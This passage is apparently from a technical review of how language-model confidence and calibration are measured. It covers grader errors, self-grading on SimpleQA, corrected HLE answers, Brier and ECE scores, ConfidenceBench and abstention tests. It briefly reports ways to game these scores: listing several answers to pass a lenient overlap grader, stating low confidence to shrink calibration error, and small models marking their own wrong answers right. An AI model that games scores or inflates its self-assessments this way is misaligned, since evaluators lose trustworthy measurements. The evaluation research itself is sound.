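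The main example is answer length. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words an answer shares with the reference answer. The usual version, F1, lowers the score for extra words. If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", the reply "Wout Weghorst" scores 1, but "Wout Weghorst, who scored twice that night" scores only 0.44. With the common threshold of 0.5, the grader marks the longer reply wrong.

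A popular confidence measure multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token. Every factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower confidence. The long correct answers that the grader wrongly rejects therefore tend to have low confidence, which makes the measure look better at spotting mistakes than it is.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods and seven graders on four question-answering datasets, using four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. When they changed only the grader, keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed, the ranking of the methods changed. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer did about as well as more sophisticated methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language models did the grading.

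Four raters then graded each of 450 answers from one of the models, 150 from each of three datasets. The two model judges agreed best with the raters: Qwen2.5-72B, a general model given a grading prompt, and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. Their grades did not clearly depend on length. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words had the next-best agreement, although a model could exploit it by listing several answers.

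The experiment gives good reason to prefer a model judge to a word-overlap score, but it provides less evidence about stated confidence, which was not among the eight methods. The models answered in one brief sentence, and the prompt did not ask them to express doubt. The raters also had to judge each answer only against the reference answer, not their own knowledge, so their grades could not reveal wrong reference answers.

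Santilli and colleagues call the AUROC under random errors noisy but unbiased, although their appendix describes a bias toward 0.5. Both descriptions make sense if "unbiased" refers to the comparison between measures, since random errors move every measure's AUROC toward 0.5 by the same factor and so favor none of them. The gaps between measures also shrink. In the example above, random rejections reduce a true lead of 0.040 to 0.036, so evaluators need slightly more answers to detect it.

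Even random grading errors can correlate with confidence when right and wrong answers are pooled. If a judge accepts a random 5% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, its error rate may be higher on low-confidence answers because more of them are wrong. A plot of overall error rate against confidence could therefore suggest that confidence biases the judge when it does not.

### Choosing a grader to favour a measure

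If the ranking depends on the grader, researchers can pick the grader that makes their method look best, deliberately or not. To measure the possible gain, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the grader and settings that most improved the ranking of each of 14 uncertainty measures, then counted how often that measure reached the top three. Their reference was the average result over several model judges.

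Thirteen of the 14 measures improved. One that uses only the least probable token in the answer ranked in the top three in 50% of cases, up from 12.5%. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens, rose from 12.5% to 44%, and even answer length rose from 31% to 56%. The search did not include stated confidence, but evaluators who test it must make the same choices of grader, prompt and threshold.

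To make such selection harder, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several judges with different prompts and underlying models. They compute an AUROC from each judge's verdicts and take the mean, which generally gives a different result from computing one AUROC on majority-vote verdicts. Adding judges brought little further benefit after about ten calls.

Averaging across judges reduces the effect of one judge's peculiarities but not of a bias that they all share. Four judges that each reject 10% of the hedged right answers in the example would still give an average AUROC of 0.723. In one test, the models had to write text that met fixed requirements, which a program could check exactly. A text could meet every requirement and still differ completely in meaning from the reference text, so most judges failed to reproduce the ranking of uncertainty measures based on the exact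 check. Only the largest judges came close, and only with a prompt adapted to the task.

The same study's formula for errors that depend on the answer assumes that a comparison between a correctly graded answer and a misgraded one has an even chance of going either way. That is reasonable if the misgraded answers have typical confidence for right or wrong answers. In the hedging example the chance was 81%, so the formula would understate the AUROC that the judge produces.

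### Errors that hide the best measure

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, looked at how often researchers check for such problems. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language processing papers, from 2020 to March 2026 and found 67 relevant papers on uncertainty in generated text. Language model judges were the most common graders, used in 26 papers, while 19 papers used word overlap, 14 used exact or approximate matching, and 11 used text similarity. Some papers used more than one method.

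Only six of the 67 papers used human labels as a grading method. Ilia and Aziz count the other 61 (91%) as automated, and found that 14 of these (23%) had compared the grader with people. The 61 include seven papers whose grader Ilia and Aziz could not identify, and excluding those raises the share to 26%. They add that even fewer papers checked the resulting evaluation of uncertainty.

Their experiments used 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 200 questions from AmbigQA, of which half were ambiguous. Four small open models answered the questions, which gave 12 combinations of model and question set with 100 answers each. The researchers labelled the answers themselves, and a second person also labelled those from two of the 12 combinations. Agreement was high: Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88 for one and 0.75 for the other.

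They then compared seven confidence measures under human and automatic grades. They grouped the automatic graders by F1 score for identifying right answers, which combines sensitivity with the share of "right" verdicts that are correct. Good graders scored above 0.7, medium ones between 0.3 and 0.7, and poor ones below 0.3.

On average across the 12 combinations, good graders lowered the AUROC of the best measure by about 0.04 and hardly changed that of the worst. Poor graders lowered the best measure's AUROC by 0.12 and raised the worst's by 0.12. In one combination, the worst measure's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.96. A user who relied on poor graders could therefore choose one of the least useful measures over the most useful one.

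Stated confidence ranked first of the seven measures in three combinations and fourth in two. The table gives its AUROC under human grades and its average AUROC under each group of automatic graders. The published summary covers only the measures ranked first, fourth and seventh, so it has no stated-confidence figures for the other seven combinations.

| Questions and model | Rank, human grades | AUROC, human grades | Good graders | Medium graders | Poor graders |
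|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Llama 8B | 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Llama 3B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | 4 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Qwen 7B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When stated confidence truly ranked first, good graders gave it an average rank between first and third, and poor graders between fourth and sixth. When it truly ranked fourth, the effect was less consistent. On TriviaQA with Llama 3B, good graders left its AUROC unchanged but raised its average rank to 2.5 because they lowered the scores of other measures.

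Random grading errors would explain part of the drop in the best measures' scores. If errors multiply each measure's distance from 0.5 by 0.8, an AUROC of 0.92 falls to 0.84, while one of 0.55 falls only to 0.54. With only 100 answers, the measure that comes first under one person's labels has also probably benefited from chance, and it may lose some of that benefit under slightly different labels.

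Random errors don't explain everything, because the factor differed between measures. On TriviaQA with Llama 8B, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 was multiplied by 0.74 for stated confidence with good graders, but by 0.88 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. Random errors could not have raised a measure's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96 either. A strict grader such as exact matching may have accepted only a few answers in some sets, which would make its AUROC unstable, so the extreme values deserve less weight than the general pattern.

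Among graders that agreed well with people (F1 of 0.8 to 0.9), some reproduced the human-based ranking of the measures much better than others. Ilia and Aziz trace this to which answers the grader got wrong, which a single figure for overall quality does not show. On TriviaQA with Llama 8B, a lenient version of ROUGE-L and two language model judges had similar F1 scores, but ROUGE-L seemed to unfairly penalise stated confidence more often than the judges did.

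In these experiments, the researchers asked for the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, in a separate prompt after the model had answered. The graders never saw this number, so any link between it and their grading errors must have come through the answer or the question. An HLE judge reads the confidence along with the answer, so the number could also influence its grading directly.

### A model that grades itself

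When the answering model is also the judge, the same mistaken belief can make it confident in a wrong answer and lead it to mark that answer correct, even when it is given the reference answer. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model for both tasks could inflate the apparent quality of its confidence, although they expect the effect to be limited because good judges make few errors.

Chhikara tested this arrangement on SimpleQA. Six models answered the questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini graded every model in the main results, and each model graded itself in a second set. The table leaves out GPT-4o-mini because it graded itself in both.

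| Answering model | Accuracy, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Accuracy, graded by itself | ECE, GPT-4o-mini as judge | ECE, graded by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 36.8% | 0.450 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4% | 21.0% | 0.612 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 8.2% | 0.799 | 0.780 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 9.3% | 0.810 | 0.790 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 9.5% | 0.799 | 0.771 |

All five models gave their own responses a higher accuracy than GPT-4o-mini gave them, and Llama 3 8B nearly doubled its score. Manual inspection confirmed that the smaller models sometimes misgraded responses, so at least part of the increase probably came from grading errors. Chhikara also reports that small judges tended to avoid the grade for responses that attempt no answer, but in the totals all five models used that grade slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini did. In a separate check of GPT-4o-mini, three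 people graded 100 responses, with a reported kappa of 0.82.

Grading errors could still be related to confidence even though the calibration errors barely changed. These models are overconfident at nearly every level, so the ECE is roughly their mean confidence minus their accuracy. An extra "right" verdict lowers that difference by the same amount whether the model stated high or low confidence in the answer. The ECE of Llama 3 8B fell by less than half as much as its accuracy rose, so the ECE and accuracy calculations may also include different responses.

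AUROC could show a much larger effect. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are right. It states 90% confidence on half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, and 50% on the rest. Its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the model grades itself and marks 45 wrong answers as right, roughly the increase for Llama 3 8B. If all 45 have a stated confidence of 90%, the AUROC rises to 0.63. If they are spread evenly over both levels, it stays at 0.5. Chhikara did not test which case is closer to the truth, but anyone with the saved responses and an independent set of grades could.

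The risk is easy to overlook because some evaluation software, including Inspect Evals' BrowseComp, has the answering model grade itself by default. The resulting accuracy figures may look reasonable for strong models, as they do for GPT-4o here, but self-grading raises small models' measured accuracy by several points.

### Wrong reference answers on HLE

When a reference answer is wrong, a judge that follows it can mark a confident, correct answer as wrong. In the first example, rejecting 30 firm right answers instead of 30 hedged ones would lower the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.649. Random rejections would lower it only to 0.679.

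HLE is especially prone to this problem because it was filtered for questions that leading models fail, and a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong reference answer is marked wrong. After independent audits reported errors, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts, checks by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, usually because the available experts could not settle them.

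Some corrections changed only the published reasoning, which doesn't affect scores. The main comparison therefore uses text-only questions for which the reviewers changed the question or the reference answer. These questions make up about a quarter of the text-only set, judging by their contribution to the overall gain. Each model answered every question five times.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
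|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 63% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 59% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 70% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 74% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 70% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 83% | 47% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2% | 48.5% | 79% | 44% |

Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on these questions. Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points on the full text-only set, and calibration errors fell by a similar amount. GPT-5.2's calibration error, for example, fell from 45% to 36%. Faulty questions and reference answers may therefore have caused a sizeable part of the overconfidence measured on the original benchmark.

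Calibration could have improved this much with almost no change in the models' stated confidence. For each model in the table, the fall in calibration error is within about 3 points of the rise in accuracy, as would happen if the model kept stating about the same confidence while more of its answers counted as right. If GPT-5.2 had stated 77% on each of these questions, its error would have fallen from 63% to 25%, close to the measured 28%.

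Accuracy and RMS calibration error give a rough estimate of how confident the models were on the faulty questions. Their sum is an upper limit on mean confidence, and the mean should be close to that limit when a model is overconfident by similar amounts throughout. On the original questions, the sum for GPT-5.2 is 77% on the faulty subset and 78% on the full set. For the other six models, the two sums differ by at most 3.5 points. The models were probably almost as confident on the faulty questions as on the rest, so their stated confidence was of little use for detecting a wrong question or reference answer.

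The only direct evidence concerns errors in the question itself. Correcting these errors raised the models' mean confidence by 1.8 to 11.1 points, so the models had been somewhat less confident when a question was ambiguous or lacked information. A wrong reference answer should not have this effect, because the answering model never sees it. Confidence figures for questions in which the reviewers changed only the reference answer would show whether the false rejections fall mainly on confident answers.

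The size of the gain also depends on how the reviewers found and corrected the faults. They identified questions partly by extreme disagreement between the models' answers and the reference answer, and some of the corrections were suggested by models. Experts made the final decisions, but this process could still favour corrections that match leading models' answers. If it did, the results would overstate both the models' accuracy and the improvement in their calibration.

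The corrections mattered less for comparisons between models. On the full text-only set, all seven calibration errors fell by 7 to 10 points, and the ranking stayed the same except that the corrections broke a tie between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Both had errors of 56% before the corrections, and 49% and 46%, respectively, after them.

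## Which scores suit judged confidence data

Correcting HLE's reference answers lowered the models' calibration errors, even though their stated confidence probably barely changed. A model can also lower its calibration error on a hard test by stating less confidence on every question, even if its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Lower confidence on a hard test

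Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers right. If it states 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE and RMS error are both 80 points. Both fall to 40 points if it always states 50%, and to zero if it always states 10%. In all three cases, the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence stated before and after reasoning, warns that ECE can mislead on its own for this reason.

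Han and colleagues checked whether o3's low calibration error on HLE was more than this. They kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
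| o3-mini (high, text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

o3 would have had almost the same error if its stated confidences had been random numbers. They were spread nearly evenly over the scale, and when Han and colleagues plotted accuracy in ten confidence groups, they saw no clear relation between confidence and accuracy. The other models had far larger errors than random numbers would give because they stated high confidence on most questions. Their confidences were not necessarily worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Random confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, and o1 could have an AUROC well above that with an error of 83%.

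The published errors seem slightly too low. The mean confidence of o1 exceeds its accuracy by 85 points, so its RMS error must be at least 85, but the table lists 83. The comparison with random confidence should still hold if the same calculation produced both columns, but the two-point difference for o3 is too small to mean much.

All four models stated less confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, where they got nearly everything right. o3's mean stated confidence on GSM8K was 84%, or 90% with a slightly different prompt. The models' confidence apparently reflected HLE's greater difficulty, even though o3's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones within HLE.

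Evaluators can compute a random baseline from saved pairs without calling any model again. They could also shuffle a model's own confidences among its answers. If shuffling barely changes the calibration error, the error comes from how high the confidences are overall, not from which answers they belong to.

### Twenty answers grouped in different ways

Every row of the table covers the same twenty invented answers, and only the grouping differs. The model states 95% confidence on eight answers and gets six right, 85% on four and gets two right, 75% on four and gets all of them right, and 35% on four and gets two right.

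| Groups | ECE | RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Two of equal width | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Five of equal width | 0.23 | 0.233 |
| Ten of equal width | 0.23 | 0.240 |
| Two of ten answers each | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Twenty of one answer each | 0.36 | 0.48 |

When all answers are in one group, underconfidence at 75% and 35% cancels most of the overconfidence at 95% and 85%. Splitting a group never lowers either error, because gaps that cancelled before now count separately. Using too few groups can therefore hide miscalibration, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports such underestimates even with 15 groups. With too many groups, chance variation is counted as miscalibration. A group of one answer is either 0% or 100% right, so even a calibrated 75% looks at least 25 points off.

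The fifth row has a range because the four answers stated at 85% fall across two groups of ten, and the method doesn't specify which two go in each group. The split can depend on the order of the answers in a file. The ECE is 0.26 if both correct answers among the four land in the lower group, and 0.07 if both land in the upper group.

Such ties are normal for stated confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that each model's three most common values covered 78 to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100% in 68% of its responses. Dai and Wang used ten groups of equal width but also computed ECE with 15 groups and with adaptive ones, because the choice of groups matters more when confidences cluster like this. Ties have a much smaller effect in a large dataset than in the example, but they can still affect a comparison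 between two models with similar scores.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that groups with equal numbers of predictions usually give a less biased estimate than groups of equal width, and that the best number of groups depends on the sample size. Its experiments used image classifiers, whose computed probabilities rarely tie, so the advice may not apply to stated confidence. There it seems safer to give each common value its own group and merge rare values with their neighbours.

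Squaring makes little difference in this example because no group has a very large gap. It matters much more when a few answers have huge gaps, as can happen when missing confidences default to 100.

Calibration error also depends on sample size. By chance alone, a calibrated group of $n$ answers with accuracy $p$ has an average gap between confidence and observed accuracy of about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If a calibrated model always states 70% and evaluators sort its answers into ten equal groups, its ECE will average about 0.12 on 100 questions and 0.02 on 2,500. Calibration errors from small and large tests therefore aren't comparable, even if the formula and the number of groups are the same.

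### Scores that favour the true probability

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states $c$. Its expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p - 2pc + c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the number the model states, and the squared term is zero only when $c = p$, so stating any other number gives a worse score on average.

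Other plausible scores fail this test. One is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which is the ECE with one answer per group. Its expected penalty is $p + (1-2p)c$, a straight line in $c$, so a model that is 60% sure would do best to state 100%.

With large groups, ECE does not reward honesty. Suppose a model's answers are 90% likely to be right on half the questions and 30% likely on the other half. The model can state those numbers or state 60% throughout, and with enough questions the ECE is zero either way. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.15 for the first policy and 0.24 for the second.

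The Brier score is also useful for training because it is proper. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add it to the usual reward for correct answers so that a model is rewarded for stating calibrated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a version of properness for models that choose among a fixed set of confidence values. Such a model does best by putting all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right.

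When a judge supplies the outcomes, the stated confidence that scores best is the probability that the judge will mark the answer right. If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, an answer that is 99% likely to be right has only a 94% chance of being marked right. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to state 94%, because stating the true 99% would get a slightly worse score.

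### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score can be split further than into calibration and refinement. If group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, all stated at $c_k$, and a share $a_k$ of them are right, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2 \;+\; \bar a(1-\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The first sum is the squared RMS calibration error. The second measures discrimination, because it grows as the groups' accuracies move apart, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on accuracy.

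For the twenty answers, this gives 0.0575 − 0.035 + 0.21 = 0.2325. A model that always stated its own accuracy, 70%, would score 0.21, so these confidences score worse than a constant 70%.

The last term is a problem when evaluators compare models. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.0475 at 5%, so a model that gets almost every answer wrong can get an excellent Brier score by stating low confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports a milder case on HLE, where GPT-5-nano has a Brier score of 0.332 and Gemini-3-Flash a worse one of 0.485. Yet if a user discarded the least confident answers one by one, the accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over all the steps, would be 53% for Gemini-3-Flash and 18% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano stated 51% confidence on average and Gemini-3-Flash 89%, and the lower figure gives GPT-5-nano a large advantage in Brier score on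 a test where most answers are wrong.

Comparing each score with $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ removes some of this advantage. It shows whether the stated confidences did better than giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy.

### The logarithmic score and a single misread 100

The logarithmic score is also proper. For a stated confidence $c$, its penalty is $-\ln c$ if the answer is right and $-\ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%.

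The logarithmic score's infinite penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence suits judged data badly, although it makes sense for a forecaster who should never claim certainty. If a judge misreads 10% as 100% on one wrong answer out of 2,500, the average logarithmic score becomes infinite, while the Brier score rises by 0.0004. The same happens if the judge marks a right answer stated at 100% as wrong, or if a wrong answer has no stated confidence and HLE assigns its default of 100%.

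Evaluators could cap confidences at 99%, but the choice of cap strongly affects the average log loss. In Dai and Wang's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the answers it stated at 100%, so about 14% of all its answers were wrong at full confidence. These wrong answers alone add about 0.66 to its average log loss with a cap of 99%, and about 0.99 with a cap of 99.9%.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score as its main measure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and ran each of 15 models on them three times. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, and single words from well-known books. A quarter are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

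Models reply in a machine-readable format with a letter for their answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for their confidence. The prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Software can compare the letter with the answer key, so a judge doesn't have to interpret free text. If the software can't read a reply, or the model refuses, the evaluators record 25% confidence and a random letter. They argue that dropping these replies would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

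ConfidenceBench penalizes refusals much less than HLE does. It scores a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which has an expected penalty of 0.1875, while HLE scores it as a wrong answer at 100% confidence, which has a penalty of 1. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, 18.7%, mostly because it declined to reproduce copyrighted text. These refusals would add 0.035 to its Brier score under the ConfidenceBench rule and 0.187 under the HLE rule. It is unclear whether the published averages include refusals, since the results table counts only replies that were not refusals.

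The benchmark's baseline is also 0.1875. The table adds the score each participant would get by always stating its own accuracy.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier | Brier if always stating own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
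| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tie on the Brier score, but Gemini owes more of its score to accuracy. Compared with always stating a confidence equal to its own accuracy, Opus 4.6 improves the score by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.1, scored worse than 0.1875, which is the score of a guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence. Opus 4.1's stated confidence was still informative, because it scored better than a constant confidence at its own accuracy would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat neither baseline, and it stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence on nearly every question.

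Some models would rank differently by ECE than by Brier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower ECE than Opus 4.5 but a clearly worse Brier score. With only 200 questions, ECE also can't distinguish the best models well. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 200 answers evenly over ten groups would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance, close to the best models' ECEs.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning generally improve calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high, so more effort helped only up to a point. At low effort it also did worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano. On the unknowable questions, the better models stated about 25% but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. The human result comes from one volunteer who had internet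 access and a minute per question, so it is a rough reference point at most.

### Scoring the decision to answer

Evaluators can avoid extracting a confidence altogether by observing whether a model chooses to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score is

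$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) In ordinary right-or-wrong grading the threshold is 0, so guessing always pays at least as well as abstaining. That was the main scoring method in nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed, including HLE. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer benchmark of factual knowledge, does penalise wrong answers more than abstentions.

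This method is closely related to the Brier score. Multiplying the points by $1-t$ means that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$. If the model answers whenever its confidence $c$ exceeds the threshold $t$, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns $c - c^2/2$ for a right answer and $-c^2/2$ for a wrong one. Doubling these amounts and subtracting them from the outcome, 1 or 0, gives the Brier penalties $(1-c)^2$ and $c^2$. The Brier score therefore covers every threshold at once but assumes that the model would act on its stated confidence, while an abstention test checks whether it does, one threshold at a time.

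Models often don't act on their stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the models kept answering as penalties rose. The researchers also applied the correct threshold for answering to the models' stated confidence. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more on HLE, this raised GPT-5-nano's normalised score from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models still scored below 0, the score for never answering, so their stated confidence was too high for the stakes.

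A rise in abstention can also be a response to wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention had little room to rise with the line, but that doesn't explain the fall without it. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one, which makes no sense if its belief stayed the same.

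Larger models may do better. Moon describes an earlier case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that never answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B abstained more when its confidence was lower. Without an instructed threshold, it was more likely to abstain than to answer when its confidence was below about 39%. An abstention score thus depends on both how well a model estimates its chance of being right and whether it follows the rule, and a poor score doesn't show which one failed.

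A judge is still needed to grade the answers and recognise abstentions. In Moon's tests without the extra line, 12.7% of replies had a declared abstention in the first sentence, and the judge counted another 7.7% as abstentions even though they had no such declaration there. On 240 replies labelled by hand, the judge matched the labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a rule based on fixed phrases and accepted answers.

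High penalties for wrong answers magnify grading errors. At a threshold of $t$, wrongly rejecting a right answer lowers the score by $1/(1-t)$ points, which is 10 points when $t$ is 90%. If a model answers only when it has a 95% chance of being right, its true score at that threshold is 0.50 per answer. A judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity would mark 90.5% of those answers right, giving a measured score of 0.05.

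### Sensitivity to missing values, grading errors and low accuracy

The final table applies each score to a calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers, half at 90% confidence and half at 30%. In the second column, 2% of responses, spread over both halves, break off before the answer, and the judge records them as wrong answers with 100% confidence. In the third, the judge flips 5% of its verdicts at random. The last column describes a different model, which gets 5% of answers right and always states 5% confidence. ECE and RMS error use one group per stated confidence level. The abstention score uses a threshold of 75% and assumes both models follow it.

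Missing values distort the logarithmic score most, followed by the RMS error. Random grading errors lower the abstention score by more than a quarter, a larger relative change than for Brier, AUROC or the logarithmic score, although AUROC is affected more on very hard tests. Low accuracy artificially improves the Brier and logarithmic scores most. Both are better for the uninformative model than for the informative one, ECE and RMS error are equal for the two, and only AUROC and the abstention score are better for the informative model.

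| Score | No errors | 2% missing, recorded as 100 | 5% of grades flipped | Uninformative model, 5% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| RMS error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.170 | 0.048 |
| Logarithmic (lower is better) | 0.47 | Infinite | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
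| Abstention score (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.29 if cut-off responses count as abstentions, 0.23 if wrong | 0.22 | 0 |

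## Other ways to obtain a model's confidence

A judge can misread a model's stated confidence only if it has to find it in free text. Evaluators can avoid this by asking the model to put the number where software can read it. They can also estimate confidence from other evidence, such as the model's token probabilities, the consistency of its answers or its internal activations.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Calls per question | Second model for the confidence? |
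|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate field | The question and a fixed reply format | A stated number | Text | 1 | No |
| Follow-up question | The question and the finished answer | A stated number | Text | 2 | No |
| P(True) | The question, the answer and "True or False?" | The probability of "True" | Token probabilities | 2 | No |
| Agreement | The same question, repeated | The share of samples with the commonest answer | Text | 5 to 100 | Only if wordings vary |
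| Semantic entropy | The same question, repeated | How widely the samples spread over different meanings | Text | 5 or more | Yes, to group the answers |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | A probability | The model's weights | 1, after training | Often, to label training answers |
| Calibration training | The question | A stated number | The model's weights | 1, after training | Often, to label training answers |

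The lower call counts match those in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), which took five samples per question. Computing a calibration error still requires grading each answer, so grading errors remain when a judge does this.

### A separate field or a follow-up question

Michael and colleagues asked their 11 models to reply in JSON, a format with named fields that software can read. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option. When these did not add up to 1, the researchers divided each by the total. If a model gave its four options 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, its recorded confidence in its first choice would be 67%, not 80%.

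A follow-up question can elicit the confidence separately from the answer. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gives a model its candidate answer and asks for a number from 0 to 100, either immediately or after some reasoning. The reply contains no figures from the original argument that a parser could mistake for the confidence, and whatever reads the number doesn't need to see the reference answer.

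Either format can fail to produce a readable number. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, more than a quarter of the follow-up calls using a 0–100 scale failed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini for ten self-ratings per question and got readable confidence on only 3 of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

Michael and colleagues dropped replies they could not read, along with 54 that hedged with phrases such as "maybe". They kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully, which left 2,503 of 3,270 true-or-false questions and 86 of 230 logic questions from a law school admission test. If models fail to produce a valid reply more often on hard questions, the remaining questions are easier than the original set, and the measured overconfidence is probably too low.

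### How the request changes the number

Han and colleagues noticed that o3 sometimes stated low confidence on GSM8K's school-level maths problems, with no obvious pattern. To find out why, they changed the HLE prompt slightly to ask for an explanation of the confidence score as well as the answer. o3's calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, while its accuracy went from 96.7% to 96.9%. It no longer stated confidences between 0 and 50%, but it still did not explain its scores.

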